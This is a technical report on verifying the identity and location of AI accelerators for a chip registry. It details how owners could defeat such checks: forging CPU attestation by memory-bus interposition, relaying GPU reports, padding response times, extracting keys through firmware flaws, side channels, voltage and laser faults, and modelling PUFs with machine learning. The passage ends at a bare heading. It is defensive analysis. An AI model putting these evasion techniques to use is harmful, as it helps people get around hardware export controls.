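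The researchers placed a recording device between a server's CPU and its memory. The device captured only encrypted data, but the CPUs they tested always encrypt a given value at a given memory address to the same result, so an observer can recognise repeated values. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which an owner has. The researchers built their equipment for less than $1,000, using second-hand electronics, tweezers and simple soldering irons, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000.

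They tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon Scalable and AMD Zen 5 processors, both with DDR5, the current type of server memory. From an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, they extracted the key the CPU uses to certify its attestation keys. With that key, they could sign false statements that software was running in an Intel TEE. On the AMD system, they recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, which seriously breached its secrecy, but they did not extract an AMD attestation key.

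The researchers could present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own without extracting a key from a GPU. Two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and an interface to a language model, accepted it while their workloads ran without TEE protection. Nvidia's scheme depends on the CPU to show that the attestation comes from the same computer. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, the researchers described the confidential virtual machine as the "trust anchor" for GPU confidential computing. Software in a genuine confidential virtual machine requests a report from the GPU attached to it. If an attacker can forge the evidence that the virtual machine is genuine, his own software can fetch the report from a GPU anywhere.

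A registry that compared device keys would have done better than these applications, because it would have rejected any GPU whose key did not match the entry. But it would still have accepted a report from the registered GPU in another computer.

The researchers could use one extracted Intel key to sign false statements on any CPU, so an attacker's cost does not rise with each additional server. If a thousand servers all presented certificates for the same CPU, a registry could detect this only if it had recorded which CPU belonged in which server.

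Neither CPU manufacturer offered a fix. In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel named its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors and said physical attacks of this type were outside the scope of its protection. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no mitigations. Intel also indicated to the researchers that updating the CPU's internal code could not change how existing processors encrypt memory. Chuang and colleagues therefore expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

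The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, since the bank can trust the company to stop strangers from physically tampering with the servers. It doesn't help a registry, because the owner under inspection may be the one doing the tampering. Chuang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in blockchain services that let anyone join with a server that passes attestation, wherever the server is.

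### Tying the GPU to its host

One way to make relays harder is to require proof that a GPU is attached to a particular computer. Adding the computer's name to the challenge does not achieve this. Suppose the registry sends

c = H(n ‖ P),

where n is a fresh random number and P is the public key of the declared host. A relay can forward c to the distant GPU, which will sign it without knowing whether P belongs to its own host or to a machine on another continent. To tie itself to a host, the GPU must add something that it has learned for itself.

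The encrypted session between the GPU and its host could provide this. When confidential mode starts, the driver and the GPU agree on a master secret and use it to derive the keys that protect their traffic. If the GPU and the CPU each included a hash of this session in their signed reports, matching hashes would show that the two had set up a connection with each other. A borrowed GPU report would contain the hash of a different session.

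Intel's combined check collects evidence from the CPU and the GPU separately and returns both results in one signed document. Intel prefers this to checking the GPU alone, but the GPU can be in either a local or a remote server, so the combined result does not by itself prove that the GPU is in the same machine as the CPU. Trusted I/O should link the GPU to the CPU more closely. As Gu and colleagues describe it, a trusted component on the CPU side checks the device's identity and state before the virtual machine admits it, and the hardware then encrypts the traffic between them.

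Someone who has stolen the CPU's attestation key can forge the CPU's half of the evidence, however strongly the CPU and GPU are tied together. More simply, the owner can move the whole server, with the two still correctly tied together, and relay the network traffic to it.

Host binding becomes more useful once the registry knows where the host is. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are introducing checks on a server's location, or lists of approved CPUs in physically secure places. A registry could build such a list by having inspectors record the CPU keys at each declared site. A GPU tied to one of those CPUs would then normally be within a few metres of it. Inspectors would also need a way to stop the owner from later moving the CPU or opening the server to extract the CPU's key.

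The switch trays in Nvidia's GB200 racks can attest as well. If a registry required a rack's switches to answer alongside its GPUs, a cheat would have to move more hardware or relay answers from it. The registry would need to choose the challenge number itself, because an answer to a number chosen by the owner's equipment could be weeks old. According to Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View*, the challenge is optional in one of the interfaces, and a controller on the tray generates one if the caller does not.

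### Limiting the answer time

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) points out that Nvidia's attestation gives no evidence of physical location. Timing can provide some, because a signal takes longer to travel to a distant GPU and back. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the policy research institute IAPS, proposes using landmarks, which are trusted servers in known places, to send challenges and time the signed replies. It estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

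Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. The challenge and the reply each have to cover the distance, so a reply that arrives T milliseconds after the challenge must come from within

D = 200T / 2 = 100T km

if both travel through fibre. A reply after 5 ms, for example, comes from within 500 km.

In practice, an honest reply spends part of its time in queues, in network equipment and in the chip. The verifier has to set its time limit, T_max, high enough to accept nearly all honest replies, including slow ones. If the fastest honest reply takes T_min, a cheat can use the difference for a relay of length

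d = 200(T_max − T_min) / 2 km.

If the difference is 1 ms, d is 100 km, because the signal can travel 200 km in that time but has to go out and come back. If the difference is 10 ms, d is 1,000 km. Any variation in the GPU's response time counts too, so if a busy GPU sometimes takes 5 ms longer to answer than an idle one, the verifier must allow for another 500 km.

The 100 km figure assumes that the relay uses fibre. A radio signal through air travels about one and a half times as fast, which raises the distance to about 150 km per millisecond. IAPS considered using the speed of light in a vacuum for all its calculations, because no relay could exceed it. After trying this with real network measurements, it judged that honest chips would often fail to prove they were close enough, perhaps in more than half of cases.

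Indirect internet routes make the problem worse. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that passed through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. It travelled 11,050 km, although the direct distance is 7,500 km. An honest owner usually has to accept such detours, while a well-funded cheat can lease a private fibre line that is straighter and less congested.

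### How small the gap can get

To try to reduce the variation, Rajaraman and colleagues simulated a GPU with a 5G radio in the same package. The radio would communicate with a base station run by a licensed carrier, so timed messages would bypass the owner's operating system and internal network. Each simulated chip answered 1,000 challenges in each of 20 versions of the cell.

With an ordinary 5G configuration, the gap between the fastest reply and the time limit was 39.28 ms, long enough, according to the formula, to hide a 3,928 km relay. The simulated verifier rejected only 0.4 per cent of replies over a 1,000 km relay, because replies often had to wait for the next transmission slot anyway and the relay delay fell within that wait. It rejected every reply only when the relay was 2,000 km or longer. The formula gave a longer distance partly because its value for the fastest reply came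 from two unusually quick replies among 20,000.

A configuration for fast, reliable messages cut the gap to 2.60 ms, equivalent to 260 km. The verifier rejected 1 per cent of replies at 50 km, 27 per cent at 150 km, 99 per cent at 250 km and all of them at 300 km and beyond.

Repeated challenges can detect shorter relays. The researchers set the limit so that an honest chip would miss it about once in 1,000 tries, and they flagged any chip that missed nine or more of its last 1,000. If misses are independent, an honest chip has about a one-in-a-million chance of a false flag in each set of 1,000. On their simulated replies, this rule flagged all 20 chips behind a 100 km relay, after a median of 374 challenges. At 50 km it flagged 14 of the 20.

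These results come from a lightly loaded simulation with one chip in each cell. The researchers do not claim that a real network would match them, and it is unclear how a verifier could calibrate the time limit without interference from the owner. The design also requires a GPU with a built-in radio, so it cannot help with accelerators already in use. For those, messages must pass through the owner's server, which adds timing variation.

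Even a good timing result locates a chip only within a region. IAPS uses the example of Gdansk in Poland and Kaliningrad in Russia, which are about 100 km apart. Someone hiding a chip in Kaliningrad could easily add enough delay to make both cities plausible. Timing also cannot distinguish a declared data centre from an undeclared one in the same city.

An owner can always make a reply slower, so a late reply does not show that the chip is far away. In a 2010 experiment that IAPS cites, Gill and colleagues added delays to shift a device's estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. A registry should therefore ask each chip for a reply fast enough to prove that it is near a trusted landmark, and treat a slow reply as missing evidence. The landmarks also need protection, because anyone who controls one can report false times.

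### When someone has copied the key

Timing gives the location of the device that signs the reply. If only the registered GPU has the key, this is also the GPU's location. IAPS explicitly assumes that the adversary cannot obtain the chip's secret key.

Suppose an owner has extracted the keys of 1,000 registered GPUs. He can load the keys onto one ordinary server at the declared site and send the GPUs abroad. The server answers all 1,000 challenges with the correct keys and well within the time limit, because it is close to the landmark and mostly idle. The owner no longer needs a relay, and the GPUs need not be online. A tighter time limit won't expose him, because his server may well answer faster than a busy GPU.

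A cheat may not need the permanent key. Full public-key signatures are slow and their timing can vary, so a fast protocol may use them only to set up a temporary shared key for the timed replies, as Rajaraman and colleagues do. Anyone who copied the temporary key could give it to a device near the landmark, and that device could answer on time until the registry required a new key.

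## How hard it is to extract a key from a chip

Most ways of cheating a registry tie up a real accelerator. A relay, for example, works only while the registered chip stays online. Extracting the key removes this limit, because an attacker can copy it onto any number of computers, each of which can answer as the registered chip.

A computer that only signs messages with the stolen key would fail an on-site examination that measured its computing speed. An attacker also could not simply write the stolen key into another accelerator, because that accelerator's fuses already hold a different key. But software on the accelerator's server could intercept challenges and answer them with the stolen key.

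### Separate keys and shared secrets

Each chip has its own device identity key, but other secrets, such as a key for decrypting the manufacturer's firmware, are the same in every chip of a model. Suppose extracting a secret costs C and ruins the chip one time in ten. An attacker who wants to clone 1,000 chips with separate keys would pay 1,000C and ruin about 100 chips. If the chips all proved their identity with one shared secret, the attacker would pay C once and probably ruin none.

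In practice, the first extraction costs far more than the next, because the attacker has to work out how to do it. If this research costs F, each extraction then costs c and ruins a fraction r of the chips, and a chip is worth V, then N separate keys cost

F + N(c + rV).

If V is $40,000, CNAS's figure, and r is 0.1, ruined chips add $4,000 to the cost of each key, or $4 million for 1,000 keys. A smuggler who gains at most the price of one chip from each clone could then spend up to $36,000 on each extraction, minus that extraction's share of F. Separate keys therefore protect a registry well if c is high, but much less if most of the cost is in F, because an attacker who has cloned one chip can then clone the rest cheaply.

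Shared secrets can reduce F. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) describe how their team gained control of a security processor in an AMD Zen 3 server chip and used it to decrypt AMD's firmware. The firmware did not let them impersonate another chip, but they learned from it how every chip of that generation computes its identity keys.

Separate keys also help only if the registry checks each key it receives against the entry. The attacker then has to extract a key for every entry he wants to fake.

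### Flaws in the firmware

A firmware flaw is usually the cheapest way to get a key, because the attacker may need no laboratory and can repeat the attack on every chip that runs the same code. In *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019), Buhren and colleagues reported finding such flaws in the security processor of AMD's first Epyc server chips and extracting the keys used to authenticate these chips in attestations. As proof, they signed the paper's title with the extracted keys, so that anyone could check the signature against AMD's certificates.

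AMD published corrected firmware, but the chips still accepted any older version that AMD had signed. An attacker could reinstall a faulty version on an updated chip and extract its key. Requiring current firmware would not protect a registry, because the attacker could use the extracted key to sign a false report that the chip was running the current version.

Nvidia's H100 also checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. Gu and colleagues point out that firmware can pass this check even if it has vulnerabilities or Nvidia has revoked it. They do not report that any firmware version exposes the device identity key.

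AMD later tied its keys to the firmware version. In simplified form, the chip starts with a secret s₂₅₅ for the highest possible version number and hashes it repeatedly to get the secrets for lower versions:

s₍ᵥ₋₁₎ = H(sᵥ).

Version 7 of the firmware receives s₇, from which it can compute s₆ but not s₈, because H is impractical to invert. A flaw in version 7 therefore exposes no key for version 8, and a verifier can reject signatures from version 7 and below. The real scheme chains several version numbers in this way. Its weak point is start-up, when some part of the chip has to handle s₂₅₅ before the firmware receives its own secret.

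### Leakage of power and radiation

A chip's power consumption and electromagnetic radiation vary slightly with the data it is processing. An attacker can record these variations over many operations and look for statistical links between the recordings, called traces, and guesses at parts of the key. The attacker needs physical access to the chip but doesn't have to open it.

Much of the recent public evidence concerns the RP2350, a small, cheap microcontroller whose British maker, Raspberry Pi, has offered prizes for breaking it. In July 2025 the company challenged outsiders to extract a key from its hardened version of the standard cipher AES by measuring leakage. Nobody had won after almost six months, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, so the company made the task easier by removing one defence, the randomisation of memory accesses.

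In *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2*, Tattikota and Immler (2026) report recovering every byte of a test key, with a median of about 1.1 million traces. At their rate of about 59 traces a second, collecting that many takes a little over five hours. They used a laboratory oscilloscope and a modified circuit board, but the chip was an ordinary one. They expect the attack to work against the full set of defences after some extra processing, though they have not tried it.

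Raspberry Pi has not endorsed the result. The researchers refused its condition that they hand over all their software, and offered to let the company inspect it instead. They used the AI model Claude for major parts of the work. They think AI greatly increases what an analyst can do, although people still had to supply the initial engineering and the critical insight. If they are right, AI will reduce F.

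It is hard to say how many traces an attacker would need to extract an accelerator's identity key. If the GPU used that key only at start-up, each trace would require a restart, and 1.1 million restarts at ten seconds each would take more than four months. But signing differs from AES, and a badly designed signing circuit can reveal its key after far fewer traces.

An attacker may be able to impersonate a chip by extracting its attestation key instead of its identity key. The owner of an H100 can make it use its attestation key as often as he likes by requesting reports. If he extracted that key, he could combine it with the chip's genuine certificates and answer challenges for as long as the GPU kept the same key. A test that covered only the permanent identity key would not detect this weakness.

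### Induced faults

A brief disturbance, such as a voltage drop or a laser pulse, can make a chip skip a security check or accept code it should reject. Buhren and Krachenfels used voltage drops to take control of the security processors in three AMD Epyc chips, one each from Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3. They needed physical access to the circuit board, but they did not have to open the chip package, and their special equipment cost about $42.

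The first success on each chip took less than six hours. With the best settings, roughly one attempt in 500 to 800 succeeded. At about 1,100 attempts an hour, the average wait for a success was 13.5 minutes on the Zen 1 chip and 46.5 minutes on the Zen 3 chip, though individual waits varied widely.

The team extracted the secrets from which each chip computes its identity keys. On Zen 3, they had control early enough to obtain secrets from the top of the hash chain, so they could compute that chip's keys for every firmware version, including future ones. AMD's version scheme could not limit the damage from this attack, as it would have for a flaw in later firmware.

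At 46.5 minutes each, 1,000 such chips would take 775 hours, or about a month at one bench running day and night. If every chip also needed six hours of preliminary searching, one bench would take a little over nine months, and ten benches about a month. AMD had given each chip its own secret, but with c this low, that would not have stopped a determined smuggling network.

In 2024, Raspberry Pi's first challenge offered $10,000 for extracting a secret stored permanently in the RP2350. Nobody claimed the prize in the first month. The company then doubled it and extended the deadline to the end of the year, and four entries succeeded (Raspberry Pi, *Security through transparency*, January 2025). All four required physical access to the chip. Marius Muench, who used a voltage fault to make the chip skip an instruction, called his entry a multi-month project, so most of his cost was in F. Muench,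 Cullen and colleagues (2025) describe the attacks and propose defences in a separate, peer-reviewed paper, *Security through Transparency*.

The RP2350 has detectors that should halt it when somebody disturbs its voltage. Hextree, a security firm that Raspberry Pi hired to test them, found that the detectors missed enough faults to make an attack feasible, even at their highest sensitivity. Electromagnetic pulses aimed at a small area did not set them off. Raspberry Pi later lowered its estimates of how well the detectors work and how much a laser attack costs.

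The company then released a revised chip with stronger defences. Plin (2026), in *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, used a laser to recover a 128-bit test secret from it, even though the chip's detectors were set to maximum sensitivity and its debugging access was permanently disabled. The equipment cost about $250,000, and exposing the back of the die destroyed part of the package. After calibration, the laser could restore debugging access in as little as five seconds. According to Plin, firmware cannot fully prevent the attack.

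The five seconds are only a small part of the work. To find the right spot on the die, Plin took five series of images, each lasting about 11 hours, then scanned the area with the laser. Plin also calibrated the laser on the target chip before locking it. Somebody attacking a chip that arrived locked would have to calibrate on another chip, and Plin did not test whether the settings carry over.

### Reading the die

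With the right microscope, an attacker can read memory cells through the back of the silicon. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues, 2021) showed that the attacker doesn't need to know the chip's layout. The researchers wrote random keys into a chip, scanned it with a laser microscope after each one, and trained a neural network to recognise the key bits in the images. The tools cost about $1 million, or $100,000 for a set-up limited to one of their two techniques. An attacker could instead rent a suitable microscope with an operator from a laboratory for about $300 an hour.

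| Memory they read | Chip generation | Secret | Time per image | Estimated rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery-backed key store in a Xilinx programmable chip | 20 nm | 256 bits | 2 minutes | $509 for 50 images |
| Texas Instruments microcontroller, rest of memory empty | 180 nm | 512 bits | 13 minutes | $6,500 for 100 images |
| The same, rest of memory filled with random data | 180 nm | 512 bits | 13 minutes | $52,000 for 800 images |
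| Registers in an Intel programmable chip | 60 nm | 16 bits | 2 minutes 40 seconds | $667 for 50 images |

Some of these estimates look low. Fifty images were enough to learn a single bit of the Xilinx key from a small part of the picture, but the researchers used 100 to 150 to locate all 256 bits. Taking that many would cost about $1,000 to $1,500. In the microcontroller filled with random data, only one of the three bits they examined closely reached 100 per cent accuracy.

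Most of the cost is still in F, because the trained network should work on every chip of the same model. Another image of a Xilinx chip would cost about $10 in microscope time, plus the cost of preparing and handling the chip. The researchers did not read a key from a second chip. They relied on the network's accuracy on images it had not seen, and they expected differences between chips to matter less than the variation between their measurements.

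The method does not work on a key in permanent fuses, such as the H100's identity key, because an attacker cannot write a series of random keys into fuses to train the network. But the chip has to copy a key into ordinary memory cells to use it, and the laser can read those cells if their contents don't change during the scan. This matters most for attestation keys and other temporary keys.

An attacker may also try to read the fuses themselves. Programming leaves a visible break in a conventional fuse but creates a connection in an antifuse. According to *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), telling programmed antifuses from unprogrammed ones is difficult but can be done with a more demanding kind of electron microscope.

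In Raspberry Pi's first challenge, the security company IOActive partly read the RP2350's antifuses with a focused ion beam, a tool for cutting and imaging chips. It could tell whether at least one of two neighbouring cells held a 1, but not which. If a random 256-bit key were stored in 128 such pairs, the attack would leave about 150 bits of uncertainty on average, far too many to find the key by trying every remaining possibility. IOActive thinks further work on individual cells might separate the pairs. It also thinks the technique applies to antifuses generally, but it had not tested other designs at the time of the results.

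Raspberry Pi suggests storing each bit as a pair, either 01 or 10, so that every pair looks the same under this attack. It also recommends storing a longer block of data and hashing it to get the key, in case an attacker learns to tell the cells apart.

### From small chips to an accelerator package

None of these tests extracted an identity key from a data-centre GPU. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) argue that an adversary could extract one with ion beams or laser microscopes, but the experiments they cite, including one by Krachenfels and colleagues, were on other chips. Happel works for TamperSec, a hardware security company. TEE.fail did not need a GPU key, so it does not show how hard it is to extract one.

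Nvidia does not claim that its GPUs would withstand a laboratory attack. According to Gu and colleagues, its threat model excludes opening the package and probing the connections between the processor and its memory as highly impractical, so the GPU does not encrypt the memory inside its package. This does not show that the identity key is easy to extract, but it means Nvidia gives a registry no assurance against the attack a state would be most likely to try.

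Extracting a key from an accelerator would be harder than extracting one from a microcontroller. An accelerator's die is hundreds of times larger than the 1.37 mm² of circuitry that Plin searched for the right spot. Krachenfels and colleagues used a laser spot about 1 micrometre wide to read memory cells that were at least 1.9 micrometres across, even on the 20 nm chip. A spot that size would cover many cells in the densest memory of a modern accelerator. The researchers suspected a neural network might separate the overlapping signals but had not tried it. Special lenses can narrow the spot to about 0.2 micrometres.

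Practice is expensive too. An attacker can ruin dozens of microcontrollers for little money, but 25 ruined accelerators at $40,000 each would cost $1 million. Practising on accelerators with failed memory or computing sections would cost less, provided their security processors still worked.

The package may be less of an obstacle. In a flip-chip package, which has become common for advanced chips, the die is mounted face down, so its back faces outwards. The Xilinx chip came in such a package and needed no preparation. On an accelerator, the attacker would have to remove the cooler that covers this side and keep the chip from overheating while working.

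AMD's Epyc chips are the closest comparison, because they are also large, expensive server processors. Buhren and Krachenfels attacked one small security processor through its power supply, so they did not have to understand the billions of transistors that do the computing. Nvidia's GPUs also use small security processors to hold their keys. The AMD result is therefore good evidence that size alone doesn't protect a key. It doesn't show that the same attack works on Nvidia's hardware, which may have better defences. Nvidia has patented a circuit in which separately powered parts of a chip monitor one another's voltage, an approach that Buhren and Krachenfels considered promising. The patent does not show that any product uses the circuit.

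A state laboratory that can keep the chips for months could probably extract keys from at least some accelerators. Whether it could do so for thousands depends on c, which cannot be estimated from these experiments.

### Enclosures and coatings

A tamper-detecting enclosure around the chip package or the whole board erases the key when it senses drilling or opening. An enclosure around the whole board would block access to the wiring that Buhren and Krachenfels used, but one around the package alone would not. Neither stops an attack through a flaw in the firmware.

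The barrier has to work while the accelerator is in a warehouse or a lorry, so it needs a battery. The key must also be erasable. A chip can destroy a key stored in fuses by blowing the remaining fuses, but only if it has enough power at the moment of the attack. A false alarm would erase the identity of an honest owner's chip. The enclosure must also let through hundreds of watts of heat. A manufacturer could probably solve these problems for new products, but they make it difficult to add enclosures to accelerators already in use.

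A coating on the back of the die could provide similar protection more cheaply. It would block light, and the chip would regularly check that the coating was intact. Krachenfels and colleagues considered this a useful defence against laser and ion-beam attacks, but in 2021 they knew of no version ready for mass production.

### Keys that disappear without power

An attacker who can only take apart a switched-off chip cannot extract a key that exists only while the chip is running. To protect its key this way, a chip can recompute it from manufacturing variation at each start-up, as the next section describes, or keep it in memory that loses its contents without a battery.

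If a key disappears when the chip loses power, an owner can leave the power on during the attack. Krachenfels and colleagues switched off the Xilinx chip's main supply and read the key while a small current preserved the key memory, as a battery would. Buhren and Krachenfels attacked a running processor. A key of this kind therefore works best together with an enclosure, which can erase the key by cutting the battery when somebody breaks in, without having to destroy any fuses.

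### Independent laboratory ratings

A manufacturer's own tests may miss leakage that better equipment would reveal. Tattikota and Immler say the RP2350's designers appear to have measured leakage only with an inexpensive recorder. It takes at most 250 million samples a second, so it can accurately capture signals only up to 125 MHz, which is below the chip's 150 MHz clock speed. The designers could therefore have believed their defences worked because the recorder did not pick up the leak.

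Public challenges have a similar weakness. The second RP2350 challenge went unsolved for more than a year, but this may be due more to the small prize than to the chip's security. Tattikota and Immler put the reward below normal industry rates for the analysis.

Under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, accredited laboratories test a product and try to break it. They rate an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it takes. The RP2350 has no Common Criteria certificate. Tattikota and Immler note that the scope and refinement of the defences vary greatly between certifications, so a registry has to check what the laboratory tested. A certificate for a security chip on the board would not cover the key inside the accelerator, and one for a particular revision of a die may not apply to the next.

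A rating also usually describes the effort needed to break one chip, but a registry covers thousands. The registry should ask the laboratory to attack a batch of accelerators, including some that arrive locked, and to report the cost of the first key, the cost of each later key and the number of chips ruined. These are F, c and r in the formula. If the laboratory can extract ten keys for little more than the cost of one, the registry should not rely on signatures alone.

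## Identity from manufacturing variation: physically unclonable functions

A chip can compute its identity key each time it starts instead of storing it permanently. It can do this with a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny random differences between chips of the same design. These differences arise during manufacturing, so the factory doesn't have to write a secret into the chip.

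### The start-up values of memory cells

The most common PUFs on the market use SRAM, the fast memory inside most processors, according to *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory* (2025). An SRAM cell stores one bit in a pair of small circuits that keep each other in the same state. When the power comes on, the cell has no stored value, so it settles at 0 or 1 depending on which circuit is slightly stronger. Designers try to make the two circuits equal, but manufacturing always leaves small differences between them.

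*Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs* (Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen, 2015) describes each SRAM cell by its probability of starting as 1. A cell whose probability is close to 0 or 1 gives the same value almost every time. The pattern of these steady cells differs from chip to chip, so it can serve as a fingerprint. A cell with a probability near one half is no use for identification but is a good source of random numbers. To enrol a chip, the manufacturer switches it on several times to find the steady cells, then records their values.

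An SRAM PUF has only one response, or a few if the chip reads different parts of the memory. *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues, 2010) calls this a weak PUF. The chip keeps the response private, uses it to rebuild a secret key, and signs challenges with that key. A registry needs to store only the matching public key.

A strong PUF accepts a vast number of challenges, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ if they are 64 bits long, and returns its raw response to each. The registry records the chip's responses to some of these challenges at enrolment. To check the chip later, it sends some of the same challenges and compares the responses. It can use each challenge only once, because anyone who saw the response could replay it. It also has to keep its table of responses secret, because anyone who stole the table could impersonate every chip in it.

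"Weak" refers to the small number of challenges. Rührmair and colleagues point out that weak PUFs are not necessarily easier to break than strong ones, and their attack works only on strong ones.

### Where to set the threshold

Two readings of the same chip are rarely identical, so a verifier counts the bits that differ. Reliability is how closely repeated readings of one chip match, and uniqueness is how much readings of different chips differ. Readings of different chips should ideally differ in 50 per cent of their bits, because two unrelated random bits differ half the time.

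Suppose an inspector can read a 256-bit response directly. Each bit has a 5 per cent chance of differing from its enrolled value if the chip is the right one, and a 50 per cent chance if it is a different chip. If the bits are independent, the number of differences has these averages and standard deviations:

right chip: 256 × 0.05 = 12.8, give or take √(256 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3.5

different chip: 256 × 0.5 = 128, give or take √(256 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 8

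The inspector could accept any reading with 60 or fewer differences. The right chip would then practically never fail, and a different chip would pass about three times in 10¹⁸, so even a search through a million entries would almost never produce a false match.

Heat or age can make a chip noisier, and a lower threshold is then more likely to reject the right chip. If the noise rose to 15 per cent, a threshold of 48 would reject the right chip in about 4 per cent of readings. A threshold of 60 would reject it in about one reading in 7,000, and the inspector could then take another reading.

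Measurements from a real GPU are close to the figures in this example. On the GTX 295, an older Nvidia gaming card, Van Aubel and colleagues found that readings of one device differed by about 5 per cent and readings of different devices by 40 to 60 per cent. The second range is wider than expected for independent, unbiased cells. Each block of memory they read had more than 130,000 cells, so if the cells were independent and unbiased, nearly every comparison of whole blocks would come within half a percentage point of 50 per cent. The cells are probably not fully independent, so a registry should not assume that 256 of them give 256 bits of identity.

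A similar comparison could help buyers detect counterfeit chips. Koeberl and colleagues proposed such a scheme in 2011 using SRAM start-up values, but based its settings on a theoretical model. *Evaluation of a PUF Device Authentication Scheme on a Discrete 0.13um SRAM* later tested the scheme with data from a real memory chip.

### Rebuilding an exact key

A key must be exact, because a signature made with even one wrong key bit will not verify. The chip must therefore correct every error in the response before using it. The correction requires extra information from enrolment, called helper data, which the chip often keeps in permanent memory.

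A simple method repeats each bit of the key five times. Suppose the key bit is 1, so its code c is 11111, and five memory cells start up as w = 01101. At enrolment, the chip computes

h = w ⊕ c = 10010,

where ⊕ gives 1 wherever the two strings differ. It stores h as helper data and forgets c. At a later start-up the third cell flips, and the chip reads 01001. Combining this with h gives 11011. Most of these bits are 1, so the chip recovers the key bit correctly.

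At 5 per cent noise, three or more of the five cells will be wrong about once in 860 attempts. A 256-bit key would then fail at about a quarter of start-ups, which is too often. With 15 cells for each bit, the key would fail only about once in 21,000 start-ups, but it would take up 3,840 cells. Designers can save cells by using more efficient codes, such as the BCH and Reed-Solomon codes considered in *Early RTL Analysis for SCA Vulnerability in Fuzzy Extractors* (2020).

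Helper data can be public if the memory cells are unbiased. Someone who knows that h is 10010 can tell that the cells started as either 01101 or 10010, but the two are equally likely, so he learns nothing about the key bit. If each cell had a 70 per cent chance of starting as 1, the pattern with three 1s would be more likely, and he could guess the key bit correctly 70 per cent of the time. Van Aubel and colleagues found no general bias of this kind in the GTX 295.

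The chip must also detect altered helper data, because an attacker who changes part of it and sees whether the chip still produces a working key may learn something about the cells. If the helper data is lost, the chip can no longer rebuild its key, and an honest owner loses the chip's identity. A registry could keep a copy to prevent this, since the data need not be secret.

Error correction can leak the key. *Early RTL Analysis* considers an attacker who can disturb individual bits of the PUF and measure how long the correction takes. *Side-Channel Analysis and Countermeasures for Physical Unclonable Functions* (Tebelmann, 2023) examines leakage from BCH codes and from PUFs built with ring-shaped circuits. A laboratory that rates a PUF-based accelerator should therefore test the correction circuit as well as the memory cells.

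### Learning a strong PUF from its answers

The best-known strong PUF is the arbiter PUF. Two electrical signals start together and race through a row of stages. In each stage, one bit of the challenge determines whether the signals swap paths. At the end, a circuit called the arbiter outputs 0 or 1 depending on which signal arrived first.

Rührmair and colleagues showed that a computer can learn to predict the result. In a chip with 64 stages, the final time difference between the signals is approximately

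Δ = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + w₆₅Φ₆₅.

The weights w₁ to w₆₅ depend on the delays in that chip. The last Φ is always 1, and the others depend only on the challenge. The sign of Δ gives the response. The chip accepts 1.8 × 10¹⁹ different challenges, but anyone who estimates its 65 weights can predict nearly all its responses.

The test used simulated chips with random delays, a standard statistical method and an ordinary computer worth less than €1,000. From 640 challenge-response pairs, the program predicted new responses with 95 per cent accuracy. With 2,555 pairs, it took 0.13 seconds to train and reached 99 per cent. A real chip of this type repeats only about 95 per cent of its own responses if the temperature changes by 45 °C and the voltage varies slightly.

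In a registry check with 256 challenges, the 99 per cent model would get about three answers wrong, while the genuine chip would get about 13 wrong after that change in conditions. The registry couldn't identify the copy by its unusually low error count, because the owner could add a few errors. He could get the data he needs by watching ten such checks, which contain 2,560 challenge-response pairs. He could also collect it almost immediately by querying the chip himself, since most electrical strong PUFs run at a few million cycles per second.

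Designers have tried to prevent this by giving the same challenge to several arbiter PUFs and combining their outputs. The combined response is 1 if an odd number of them output 1. The table gives Rührmair and colleagues' results for 64-stage designs. The noise figures are calculated assuming that each individual arbiter PUF is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

| Arbiter PUFs combined | Pairs needed for 99 per cent accuracy | Training time | Noise in the combined response |
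|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,555 | 0.13 seconds | 5% |
| 4 | 12,000 | 3 minutes 42 seconds | 17% |
| 5 | 80,000 | 2 hours 8 minutes | 20% |
| 6 | 200,000 | 31 hours | 23% |

Combining more physically unclonable functions makes the design harder to learn, but it also makes a genuine chip less reliable. With six, a genuine chip would average 60 errors in 256 responses, so the threshold of 60 would reject it nearly half the time. Adding stages also makes the design harder to learn, without adding much noise. With 128 stages, learning a combination of five took 500,000 challenge-response pairs and more than 16 hours, and the researchers reported no result for six.

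Simulated chips are less noisy than real ones. To partly address this, the researchers added false responses to the training data, and their method still worked when given three to four times as many pairs. A later version of the work used over four million pairs from real chips and gave results very close to those from simulation. More recently, *Noise-Resilient Neural Network-Based Adversarial Attack Modeling for XOR Physical Unclonable Functions* reported 99 per cent accuracy on large combined designs without noise and as low as 96 per cent with it, using up to 55 per cent less data than earlier methods.

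The likely attacker in a registry owns both the chip and the server that passes on every challenge, so a registry can rely less than other products on attackers being unable to collect enough challenge-response pairs. A better defence is for the chip to correct errors in its responses and hash them before sending them. An outsider then has no simple relation between challenges and responses to learn, and must probe signals inside the chip to get the raw responses. But the chip now needs exact error correction, which a strong PUF can otherwise leave to the verifier.

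### Copying a memory PUF

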